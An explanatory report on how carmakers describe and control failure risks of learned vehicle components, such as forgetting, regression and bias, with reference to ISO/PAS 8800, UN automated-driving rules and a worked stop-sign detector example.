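# Describing and controlling AI failure risks in automotive safety systems: forgetting, regression, bias, lost resilience and eroding safety processes

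## Learned components in vehicles and the rules that cover them

Automotive AI safety is the part of vehicle safety engineering that deals with learned components, which are parts of a vehicle system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in older software. The usual example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. Other networks recognise traffic signs or predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Carmakers use these networks in emergency braking and other driver assistance, and rely on them far more in automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task for all or part of a trip.

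Vehicle safety standards were originally written to prevent or contain faults such as a failed sensor, a flipped bit in memory or a programming mistake. A learned component can pass every check for such faults, with no bug in its code and no broken part, and still miss a stop sign because its training did not cover that kind of sign in that kind of light. An unsafe output that comes from the limits of a model's training or specification is called an output insufficiency. Since 2022, standards bodies and governments have published several documents that address this problem, and most of the standards among them are already due for revision.

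### From road images to an installed network

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. It was written for BSI, the British standards body, to show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles. In this design, a video camera sends frames to a pre-processing step, which evens out the light, removes sensor noise and rejects unusable images. A neural network then draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box, for example "stop sign". Other vehicle systems combine these boxes with other information and decide whether to brake.

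In Hawkins's case, the developers started with about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. People drew and labelled the boxes around the signs, mostly by hand. Because the car was meant for Britain, the developers had to find and remove the German signs that do not exist there. Few of the images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. They held back a fifth of the images in each class for internal tests.

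Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output for a given image. A program feeds in a batch of images, measures how far the network's boxes and labels are from the human ones, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Hawkins's developers took a trained network from an autonomous truck and trained it further, which takes fewer resources than starting from scratch. They trained many candidates, kept those that met the requirements on the internal test images, and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

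Staff who took no part in the development carried out the final test, using a separate verification set they had built with many hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. The pass mark was a mean average precision of 0.90, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The selected network met this mark up to a haze level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report a limit like this to the team responsible for the wider system, which might then make the car slow down in thick fog or keep the automated mode switched off.

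Hawkins's example ends with verification. For a production car, engineers next freeze the network, fixing its weights so that it does not keep learning as the car is driven. They convert it to run on the vehicle's chip, often with lower-precision numbers to save time and power. The conversion can change some outputs, so the specification, as Hawkins notes, also requires developers to evaluate the differences between the development environment and the target hardware. After integration tests, the frozen network goes into the car with the rest of the software.

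Cars on the road then meet situations missing from the collected data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has a clause on field data and, shortly after it, one headed "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", which roughly outlines how an update works. Engineers gather images of the new situations, train the network further, test the new version, obtain approval where the law requires it, and send it to the fleet, often over the mobile network.

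Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation, that further training changes a network's weights and so makes all earlier validation obsolete. This applies to the truck network in Hawkins's example as much as to a routine update. The earlier test results no longer validate the network, but a team can still run the old test set on the new version and compare the two versions case by case.

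### Five failures

The table defines the five failures and shows what each could look like in a camera network.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Loss of an earlier ability when engineers train a model further on new data | After extra training on night images, the network no longer finds signs in fog |
| Regression | A case or situation that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not, whatever the cause | The new version misses a half-hidden sign that the old one found |
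| Performance disparity | A systematic difference in error rate between groups of people, objects or conditions; the safety meaning of "bias" | The network misses children more often than adults |
| Lost resilience | Failure to return to acceptable operation, or to a safe condition, after a fault or disturbance | Spray blinds the camera, and the car neither regains a usable image nor comes to a safe stop |
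| Erosion of safety processes | Gradual weakening of the reviews, tests, staffing and reporting on which a safety claim depends | The team drops the fog tests before a release because the network has always passed them |

Forgetting happens because a network stores everything it can do in the same set of weights. If the new images all show night scenes, training adjusts the weights for night scenes, and nothing preserves the network's performance in fog. The driver of the updated car experiences the result as a regression. But regressions also come from a changed labelling rule, a new pre-processing step, conversion to a different chip, or just a different random starting point for training. The distinction matters because engineers prevent forgetting during training but have to catch regressions before release, even if they never learn the cause.

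Average scores are a poor way to detect regression. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 2,000 test signs and the new version misses 70. The new version is better on average, but it may have fixed 60 of the old misses and started missing 30 signs that the old version recognised. If those 30 are all in fog, the update has made foggy junctions more dangerous. To detect this, the team has to score stop signs in fog as a slice, meaning a defined part of the test data with its own result.

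A disparity is a difference between groups within a single release, so even the first release can have one. The two problems overlap when an update's regressions fall mainly on one group. For example, an update might improve average performance but leave wheelchair users worse off than before.

Robustness, which is easily confused with resilience, means keeping acceptable performance while inputs vary or something disturbs them. Hawkins's network is robust to haze up to 0.5. Resilience concerns what the car does at 0.8, when the network no longer performs acceptably. The glossary in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), adopts an ISO/IEC definition of robustness as functional correctness "under any circumstances", which no test can establish. Hawkins's version names the conditions and gives a range for each, so an assessor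 can check it and identify the point at which another part of the vehicle has to take over.

Erosion of safety processes affects an organisation, unlike the other four risks, which affect a model. It harms nobody by itself. But a team that has stopped testing its model on fog data may ship ten good updates in a row, then put an eleventh on the road without noticing that the model no longer handles fog well.

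### What each standard is for

Imagine that a car runs a stop sign. Which standard bears on the failure depends on why it happened.

ISO 26262, the long-established series on functional safety, covers cases where a memory fault corrupts a network's weights. The scope statement in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, the current draft of one part of the series, limits the series to hazards from the "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance. The series therefore does not cover a network that runs exactly as built but does not perform well enough in fog.

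ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers call SOTIF, addresses that gap. It covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the function's specification is inadequate or because sensors and algorithms don't perform well enough for the situation. It applies where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its surroundings, so it suits a sign detector but not every learned component. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 instead.

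ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both older standards to AI elements. According to ISO, it covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Teams cannot use it alone, because it does not include the analysis of hazards at vehicle level, which they have to carry out under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. It also sets no pass marks. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead helps a project build its own assurance argument, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The project chose the 0.90 in Hawkins's example, and the specification has no figure to compare it with, so an assessor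 has to judge the reasoning behind it.

Shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, Ullrich and colleagues criticised automotive standards for lagging behind general AI standards in how they covered the dependence of behaviour on data and the whole life of a system. ISO/PAS 8800 has a long clause on datasets and another on measures during operation, so it addresses much of that criticism, at least on paper.

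In a car that drives itself, a sign detector is only one part of what must be shown to be safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the design, testing and operation of systems at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no such person within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers designed it. Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The document exempts systems that were already in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, so an assessor should find out early when the project began.

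UL 4600, published in the United States as *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It does not address driver attention, so it is less useful for Level 3. The "item" under assessment can include infrastructure, services and support processes where safety depends on them. Of the five documents, it most plainly covers an organisation's eroding safety processes as well as a faulty network. UL describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

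Citations of these standards need the year, because most of them are being revised. The draft of ISO 26262 Part 8 went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. A second edition of ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, will replace the 2022 text. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it. UL 4600 has not changed since its third edition in 2023.

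ISO/PAS 8800 is changing most. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues faster than a full standard but keeps valid for only a few years. ISO now lists the 2024 edition as due for revision. On 7 October 2026 its committee registered two projects for full international standards with nearly the same scope as the PAS. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts will refine for methods such as machine learning. This ISO 8800 series looks like the successor to the PAS, although ISO doesn't say so in either project entry. Both projects have only just begun, and the 2024 edition remains the one to work from. The same committee's AI working group has also begun a technical report, which DIN, the German standards body,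 lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. It may eventually offer more worked examples like Hawkins's.

ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the full 172-page text, although the document is labelled "publicly available". Statements about its clauses, here and in the sections that follow, are based on sources that can be read without buying it: the public preview (the contents list and introduction), Hawkins's use case, which reproduces many of the requirements, and papers that describe the rest. Anyone who has to claim conformity needs to buy the document and check the wording.

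### Voluntary standards and binding law

None of these five documents is law. A carmaker follows them because customers write them into contracts, a court may later ask what careful engineers did at the time, or a regulator accepts them as evidence. Legislation sets out what a manufacturer must do before selling a car, and countries organise this legislation in two main ways.

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type and approves it before sale. The European Union and Japan use this system, and the countries participating in a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals. The United States never joined that agreement and relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards without prior approval from an authority. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, tests cars already on the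 market, investigates defects and can order recalls. A second agreement, from 1998, lets countries with either system agree on common technical rules, which each must then write into its own law.

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules on automated driving under two separate agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement and provides for type approval, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 agreement. Industry associations at the session described the technical provisions as fully harmonised, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

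Regulation No. 185 is formally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that this would take "roughly one month", but the treaty notice is the more reliable source. The global regulation has been in the UN's registry since 24 June, when twelve parties including the United States, China and the EU voted for it. A country that votes in favour must put the text through its own rule-making process, but the vote does not decide the outcome. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the American representative announced plans at an earlier meeting to publish the draft for public comment. The global regulation binds no carmaker in the United States until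 such a process ends in a national rule.

UN News reports that manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system (the organised processes that keep a system safe throughout its life), show that their test environments are credible, monitor and report performance after sale, and record safety-relevant data in the vehicle. They must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, stresses that the global regulation relies on a safety case and sets no single performance figure. This approach is similar to that of ISO/PAS 8800, and it leaves an approval authority with as much to judge.

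Both UN texts cover only automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists Regulation No. 185 as applying to passenger and goods vehicles and to light four-wheelers. The regulation does not cover a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking while a human drives. In type-approval countries, that detector comes under other rules, such as UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking in cars. An engineer should first establish whether a network is part of an automated driving system, since different legal requirements can apply to the same network in two models from the same factory.

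Two days after the vote on the global regulation, China's industry ministry announced that mandatory national standards would build on it, with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The safety standard followed in August. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires simulation, field and road tests, and requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. It does not cover automated parking.

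The EU had its own rules before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles for use within a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, and for valet parking. The Commission has since amended it, most recently in March 2026. Its 2022 definitions write the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 into law. "Functional safety" concerns malfunctions, and "operational safety" concerns hazards that arise without a fault, for which the regulation gives the example of a false or missed detection. The regulation also defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. ITF doubts that simple comparisons with human driving are enough for certification, and wants regulators to also consider how automated vehicles redistribute risk among the population.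 The doubt is justified for learned components in particular, because a car can be safer than the average human driver overall and still detect one group of pedestrians worse than a human driver would.

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies only indirectly to vehicle components such as pedestrian detectors. The version the EU adopted in 2024 lists vehicle type approval among the sectors where the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to manufacturers. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account, including those on data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, when it writes new rules under the vehicle legislation. The requirements therefore apply to carmakers through type approval, if at all. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline listed with ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global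 rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), so a compliance team should work from the amended text.

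## Writing a description of an AI risk

A team has to describe a failure in writing before it can test for it or argue that it is under control. A risk description sets out how the failure arises, how it can affect the vehicle's safety and how people can manage it. The closest thing to a shared international set of these descriptions is a catalogue in preparation at WP.29, the UN forum that adopted the two automated-driving texts in June 2026. The catalogue is not a regulation, but governments and carmakers have argued in some detail over which AI failures it should include, and an engineer describing the risks for one car faces the same questions.

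### The working group and its mandate

The United Kingdom and Germany proposed the work in March 2025. UNECE's *AI* (2025), a file at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts WP.29, records their reasons. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how these were developed. Several regions were drafting general AI laws, which might not suit the car industry. The two governments wanted a new group to review the literature, write guidance on best practice, report back to WP.29 and consider whether further work was needed.

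Six countries and the EU supported the proposal, but the EU's representative said the group's results should not prejudge the need for further steps, such as drafting regulatory requirements. Duplication was also a concern, since WP.29 had looked at draft guidance on AI in 2023, according to UNECE, and its guidelines on automated driving already touched on the subject. AAPC, which represents American carmakers, asked that any new group complement the existing ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

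The informal working group on AI first met in August 2025. According to UNECE, its chairs come from the UK, Japan and the United States. "Informal" means that its experts develop proposals for WP.29 outside the UN's formal rules of procedure. The first work plan allowed one year, which proved too short, and in March 2026 WP.29 adopted revised terms of reference. The original proposal was for a "best practice guidance document". The new terms, in UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026), specify a "reference document including guiding questions and answers". That is a smaller task, since a reference document can describe what companies and standards bodies do now without defining good practice for authorities. The European Commission's representative doubted that the new terms still served a number of countries, and asked whether the group just needed more time. Sweden supported the terms but said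 that somebody will eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI, which is the problem the UK and Germany started from.

A consolidated draft, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed on 12 May 2026 under the number AI-09-06. The group met in London on 3 and 4 June and revised the draft three times. According to the session report at UNECE, the experts limited the use cases to driving functions and removed a section on other uses. The draft still covers a network that detects pedestrians, but no longer covers one that monitors the driver for drowsiness. In UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, the group said the draft was unfinished and asked for an extension to June 2027, which WP.29 granted. WP.29 wants working documents twelve weeks in advance, so the text has to be ready around March 2027.

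In July the chairs backed a reorganisation of the draft. According to UNECE's summary, the table that matches measures to individual risks would move to an annex, and the main text would instead discuss recurring themes in the standards. A redraft of 28 August, AI-11-03, illustrates the proposed structure. It includes driver assessment again, this time in an annex of use cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the June cut may not last. The group scheduled further sessions in Tokyo in October, online in November and in Washington in January 2027.

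According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafting guidance that builds on the August text allows changes to the risks only through change requests, which the experts decide on in plenary. The draft form for these requests includes the original wording, the revised wording and a reason. Under the guidance, the chapter on risk management should also avoid prescriptive language and suit both type approval and self-certification.

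### What the catalogue contains

The main texts include the group's own drafts and an industry version, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), by OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle manufacturers and European parts suppliers. The table gives the order in which the texts appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | AI-07-06 | First catalogue of prospective risks |
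| 22 April | AI-08-11, from OICA and CLEPA | 14 risks in five lifecycle stages |
| 23 April | AI-08-05 | 23 risks in the same five stages, with relevant standards for each |
| 23 April | AI-08-13, from the UK | Six organisational risks to add to the catalogue |
| 12 May | AI-09-06 | The five stages plus a category for the whole system |
| June | WP.29-199-26 | The draft before WP.29, with seven whole-system risks |
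| 28 August | AI-11-03 | Redraft with the management practices in an annex |

This account follows the summaries that GlobalAutoRegs publishes for most of these papers. Anyone quoting an entry in a safety case should take the wording from the full text on the UN's server.

Each entry in the April compilation of comments, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it, has four parts: a lifecycle stage, a high-level risk with a more specific sub-level risk, a brief description, and possible ways to manage or mitigate the risk. An entry about fog, for example, might come under model training, with lack of robustness as the high-level risk and poor visibility as the sub-level risk. The 23-risk version also has longer descriptions that explain how a risk can compromise safety.

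The stages, in order, are specification, model architecture and training, data management, verification and validation, and operation. The May draft gives examples for each. In specification, a manufacturer may define the intended use badly. A model may be a black box, meaning that nobody can trace why it gave an output. Somebody may tamper with the training data (data poisoning), or the inputs on the road may differ from the training data (distribution shift). Tests may cover too little. In operation, the meaning of the inputs may change after release (concept drift), and failure detection may be limited.

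This order sorts risks by where the cause enters the work. It helps a manager assign tasks, because each stage usually has its own team. But a single failure on the road then appears under several stages. If a car misses a stop sign in fog, the specification may have left out fog, the dataset may have contained too little of it, training may have produced a fragile model, and the testers may have had no separate subset of foggy test data. A safety engineer who starts from the missed sign has to gather the related risks from all four stages.

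Canada's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a set of comments on the May draft, comes closest to covering the five failures in this reference. Canada added text to the risk descriptions on lack of resilience, "regression or catastrophic forgetting", bias as systematic performance disparities, and AI safety processes that degrade over time.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts asked the group in March to cover the effects of software updates, which is probably why one entry covers both regression and forgetting. But the people who write the measures need separate entries, because a measure against forgetting does nothing about regressions with other causes.

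Experts raised bias at the same March session. By June the draft had a paragraph on systematic performance disparities. Its number, 4.6, seems to place it under data management. Such disparities are usually blamed on data, but a network can also miss children more often because they take up fewer pixels, and more data may not fully fix that.

The May draft already listed lack of robustness as a training risk and limited failure detection as an operational risk. Neither covers recovery, so Canada's addition on resilience fills a gap.

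The entry on eroding processes has the clearest history. In April the UK proposed six organisational risks: weak governance, unclear roles and competencies, too little independence between developers and verifiers, degradation of AI safety processes over time, ineffective change management, and poor control of the supply chain. The UK argued that these factors influence how well the technical measures work at every stage. The June version of UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists "process drift" among its seven whole-system risks. This looks like a shorter name for the UK's degradation of AI safety processes, although "drift" makes it easy to confuse with concept drift, which concerns the world outside the car.

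### Fourteen risks or twenty-three

The industry version and the 23-risk version came out a day apart in April, and they define AI differently. The group's April draft defines AI-based systems as connectionist systems trained with machine learning, which in practice means neural networks. OICA and CLEPA define AI as a field of computer science that creates systems for tasks requiring human intelligence. This definition also covers a route planner with hand-written rules, to which an entry on forgetting does not apply.

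GlobalAutoRegs summarises the further cuts that the two associations asked for in June. They wanted to merge the whole-lifecycle risks with the organisational ones, and to drop the paragraph on performance disparities in favour of the one before it. They also wanted to reduce the table of management practices to the numbers and titles of standards, and questioned the need for extended descriptions.

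There are decent arguments for a short list. Every entry requires analysis, evidence and audit time, and two entries about the same failure double that work without making the car safer. Many risks in an AI project are ordinary engineering risks that older standards cover. AAPC's *AI* (2026) accordingly calls for a focus on risks that conventional testing does not capture. Its examples include predictive window defogging, which shows that a system can use AI and raise few new concerns. A long list can also become a checklist, so that an assessor checks the 23 listed risks and never considers one that is missing.

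The group exists because authorities had nothing to audit against, and that is also the best argument for a long list. An authority that has never examined a neural network will not think by itself of unreliable uncertainty estimation, the risk that a network assigns high confidence to a wrong output. France wanted to keep that entry and one on adversarial input manipulation, where somebody alters a sign or an image to fool the network. GlobalAutoRegs lists France's April input to the catalogue by title only, so these June comments are the better guide to France's position. Each risk needs its own test, and a team that follows a shorter list could easily leave out both tests.

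Two risks can safely be merged when the same test would reveal both failures and the same person would fix them. By that rule, the industry associations are right about the organisational risks, since the same managers are responsible for them and the same audit would find them, but wrong about performance disparities. A team can fill the gaps in its dataset, report the work as done and still have a network that misses wheelchair users more often than other people, because only a separate score for each group would reveal the disparity.

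The March session also asked for a flexible, non-exhaustive list. With such a list, the number of entries matters somewhat less, because a manufacturer cannot treat a risk's absence as proof that it is unimportant.

The EU's reservation has a similar effect. If the final text leaves out performance disparities and the EU later wants to regulate them, manufacturers could cite the omission as evidence that the world's experts saw no problem. The reservation is meant to block that argument. AAPC also says that the document should not pre-empt regulatory requirements, but it seems to have the opposite worry, that a descriptive list could become obligations by default. The American expert marked parts of the draft as outside the group's mandate and put other sections in brackets until consultations at home were complete. Until WP.29 or a national authority decides otherwise, what the catalogue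 includes or omits does not change what manufacturers must or may do.

### From "the model may forget" to a usable entry

The catalogue's four parts suit a document for a whole industry, which cannot include details such as the speed of a particular car or who works on it. Each project's team has to add those details. For example, the entry "the model may forget" is true of nearly every neural network that engineers train further, but it is too general for them to act on.

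Suppose a car drives itself at up to 50 km/h without requiring anyone on board to take over, and uses a stop-sign network like the one in Hawkins's example. The manufacturer's engineers are about to train the network further on night images. A usable entry, with made-up figures, could read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any further training of the released network on new images |
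| Mechanism | Training changes weights that the network needs in fog, and the new data contains too few foggy images to correct this |
| Affected situations | Junctions with a stop sign, visibility of 50 to 150 m, day or night, at up to 50 km/h |
| Vehicle-level harm | The car enters the junction without stopping and hits a crossing vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian |
| Detection method | Before release, run the old and new versions on recordings of 600 foggy approaches. Count the signs that the old version finds at 40 m or more and the new one does not |
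| Measure | Mix stored foggy images into every training batch. If the count is above zero, hold the release. Then either retrain and repeat the test on fresh recordings, or exclude fog from the operating domain |
| Owner | Head of training for the image mix; head of verification, in a separate reporting line, for the test and the hold |

A trigger should be an event with a date, such as a training run. If the trigger is "over time", nobody knows when to act. Every training run leaves a log, so an assessor can list the runs and ask for the test result from each.

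The description should include the mechanism because the choice of measure depends on it. If the network lost its ability to recognize signs in fog when engineers converted it to lower-precision numbers, adding foggy images to training would be the wrong remedy. The team can find out by testing the network before and after conversion. Until then, the mechanism is a hypothesis, and the entry should label it as one.

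The 40 m is based on the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car that brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² needs about 32 m to stop, and it travels another 7 m if the system takes half a second to react. Many image tests would count a sign detected at 20 m as a success, but that distance leaves this car room only for an emergency stop, probably on a wet road.

The number of approaches, 600, determines how strong a claim the team can make if it sees no losses. If the new version lost one sign in 200, the chance of seeing no losses in 600 approaches would be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5%. A count of zero therefore lets the team say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 0.5%. This holds only if the approaches are independent and resemble the ones the car will make on the road. Six hundred frames from one foggy morning would support a much weaker claim. The claim also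 fails if the team keeps retraining until the network passes the same recordings, which is why the measure requires fresh ones.

Whether 0.5% is low enough depends on the harm. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved can avert the accident. In this car no driver is watching, so only other road users could avert it. The ratings belong in the vehicle-level hazard analysis, and the entry should refer to the hazard there by number so that the two cannot diverge. A low rating is no reason to delete the entry. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a component that ISO 26262 rates as needing only ordinary quality management can still cause a hazard, even when nothing is faulty.

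The entry has two owners because the UK's list rightly treats a lack of independence between development and verification as a risk. A head of training with a deadline should not also decide whether three lost signs matter. If a supplier trains the network, the carmaker may never see the mix of training images, so the owner has to be someone who can demand it under the contract.

### Common faults

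The most common mistake is to name a cause as if it were a harm. The catalogue's own headings make this easy to do. Black-box behaviour, data poisoning and insufficient test coverage are all conditions that can lead to an accident, and a team that copies them into a field marked "harm" has nothing to rate for severity. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 separates the levels by treating output insufficiencies and errors as causes of unsafe vehicle behaviour. A writer can usually fix the entry by adding "so the car" and completing the sentence. For example, "The test set contains no fog, so the car may enter a junction without stopping" can go into a hazard analysis.

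A lapsed review has no single effect on the road, so the harm field of an organisational entry should list the technical entries whose measures would stop working. For example, if the manufacturer stops recording new foggy approaches, the detection method in the entry above will stop working within a few updates, so the entry on process erosion should list that entry in its harm field.

Overlap is harder to spot because each entry looks reasonable on its own. A project might have separate entries on forgetting, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage, all about the missed stop sign. The forgetting entry may rely on the foggy test set from the test coverage entry, while the owner of the test coverage entry assumes that the training team is handling the problem. One remedy is to sort the entries by vehicle-level harm and read each group together. If two entries share both a harm and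 a mechanism, one should be removed. Entries that share only a harm can stay, but each test should belong to one entry, and the others should refer to it.

The last fault is a measure that nobody can check. "Ensure that the data is representative" has no end point, and a team could satisfy "monitor performance regularly" by checking once a year. Citing a standard by title has the same problem. OICA and CLEPA propose cutting the management practices down to the numbers and titles of standards. This would keep the catalogue short and avoid bad paraphrases, but "apply ISO/PAS 8800" leaves the pass marks undecided, because that specification sets none. Titles also go out of date quickly. In June, BSI and ISO suggested to the group that ISO 8800, which they date to 2029, could become the common framework.

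In *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026), Germany and Japan recommended that the document go further and include requirements for classifying risk levels, for datasets, and for test criteria and thresholds. They also asked for a gap analysis against the design specifications, to find AI-specific risks that existing standards miss. Because of the later instruction to avoid prescriptive guidance, the final text is unlikely to contain many figures, so manufacturers will have to set their own. An assessor can test such a measure by asking what record would show that the team had not carried it out. For the stop-sign entry, that record would be a release date with no earlier comparison on foggy approaches.

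## Turning a risk description into requirements and evidence

A usable risk description contains figures, such as the 40 m and the 600 approaches in the stop-sign entry. The team must be able to explain where each figure comes from and what a passed test establishes. ISO/PAS 8800 offers a method for both. The table gives its main steps, with clause numbers from ISO's published contents list.

| Step | Clause | What the team produces |
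|---|---|---|
| Trace errors from cause to hazard | 6.7 | A causal model |
| Define the input space and derive requirements | 9 | A description of the expected inputs, and requirements with figures |
| Choose design measures | 10 | An architecture and a trained network |
| Specify and check the data | 11 | Dataset requirements and evidence that the data meets them |
| Verify and validate | 12 | Test reports for the network, the AI system and the vehicle function |
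| Analyse remaining errors | 13 | Causes of the errors and measures against them |
| Build the assurance argument | 8, Annex B | Claims linked to evidence |

The stop-sign example covers a single pass through these steps, but Hawkins expects a real project to revise its requirements, data and design as tests reveal problems.

### From root cause to hazard

ISO/PAS 8800 uses its causal model to derive both requirements and risk reduction measures. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out a model of this kind. For the foggy stop sign, the chain could run as follows:

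1. The training data contains too few foggy images. This is the root cause.
2. The trained network therefore relies on sharp edges, which fog blurs. This is the insufficiency.
3. The car approaches a junction in fog, which is the triggering condition.
4. The network draws no box around the sign. Hawkins calls such an output an AI error.
5. The later processing steps have no earlier sighting or map entry to fall back on, so they fail to compensate.
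6. The car does not brake. If another vehicle is crossing, they may collide.

An insufficiency in a network can have no effect for years, until the triggering condition occurs. A clean driving record in a dry region is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe in fog.

Burton divides safety measures into those that act during design and those that act during operation. The two kinds need different evidence. Adding foggy images to the training data during design removes a cause of errors, so the team has to show that the network improved. A plausibility check stops errors from reaching the brakes during operation, so the team has to show that it catches the errors the network still makes.

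The chain also helps after a failed test. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment in which engineers first estimate the risk of the failure and then look for its root cause in the requirements, the dataset or the model's design. If a network misses a sign that is 70% hidden, and the requirement only covers signs up to 50% hidden, the team has to decide whether the requirement is adequate before retraining the network.

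Skoglund and colleagues use the example of a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can make it overheat and release gas into the cabin. A simple monitor without AI reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. Engineers can develop this monitor under ISO 26262 and give it most of the safety responsibility. But the monitor has to be able to step in for every way the network can fail, and wherever it can't, the network must still meet some safety requirements. A stop-sign detector has no equally simple monitor. The closest option is a map of known signs, which is wrong wherever a council has put up a new sign.

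### Defining the input space

A requirement is of little use until the team specifies which inputs it covers. Hawkins defines the input space in two parts. The semantic part describes the world in front of the car, including roads, weather and light, and follows ISO 34503, a standard for specifying operating domains. The syntactic part describes the data itself, such as image size and resolution. Because the pre-processing step rejects frames that are too dark, too noisy or damaged, the network's developers can assume that such frames never reach the network. The wider system must handle the rejected frames, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe state.

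Burton writes this as a contract with a set of assumptions *A* about the input and a set of guarantees *G* about the output. For every input that satisfies *A*, the system's output must satisfy *G*. In the stop-sign case, the assumptions might be that the frame is usable, visibility is at least 50 m and a sign is within 80 m. The guarantee would be that the system draws a correct box around the sign.

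Nobody can check this for every possible image, so Burton replaces it with a probability. The guarantee must hold for at least a set share of the inputs that meet the assumptions, with each input weighted by how often the car will encounter it. Nobody knows these weights exactly. A test simply divides the number of failures by the number of test inputs, and Burton treats the result as a proxy for the failure rate on the road.

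The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a network misses 0.5% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog. If 2% of real approaches are foggy, it misses about 0.7% of signs on the road, but it misses 2.4% in a test set that is one-fifth fog. A verification set like Hawkins's, deliberately filled with hard cases, will usually make a network look worse than it is on the road, and a set collected on sunny days will make it look better. The team should report a result for each condition, then weight the results by how common each condition is on the road.

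### Three requirements for one sign

Hawkins derives three requirements by working down from the vehicle level. A vehicle-level analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The system architect then decides how many frames the network must detect a sign in before the car can respond safely, and the car's speed and braking determine how early the network must detect it.

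| Measure | Requirement | Danger if the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 m | The car drives through the junction |
| False detection | Reports no stop sign where none exists, with a probability above 99% per frame | The car brakes for nothing and another car hits it from behind |
| Location | Places the sign within 1.2 m of its true position | The car obeys a sign meant for another road or lane |

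The 80 m distance is enough to stop from speeds up to about 74 km/h, assuming the same moderate braking and half-second reaction as the stop-sign entry. The distance must be longer on faster roads, or on wet roads where braking is weaker.

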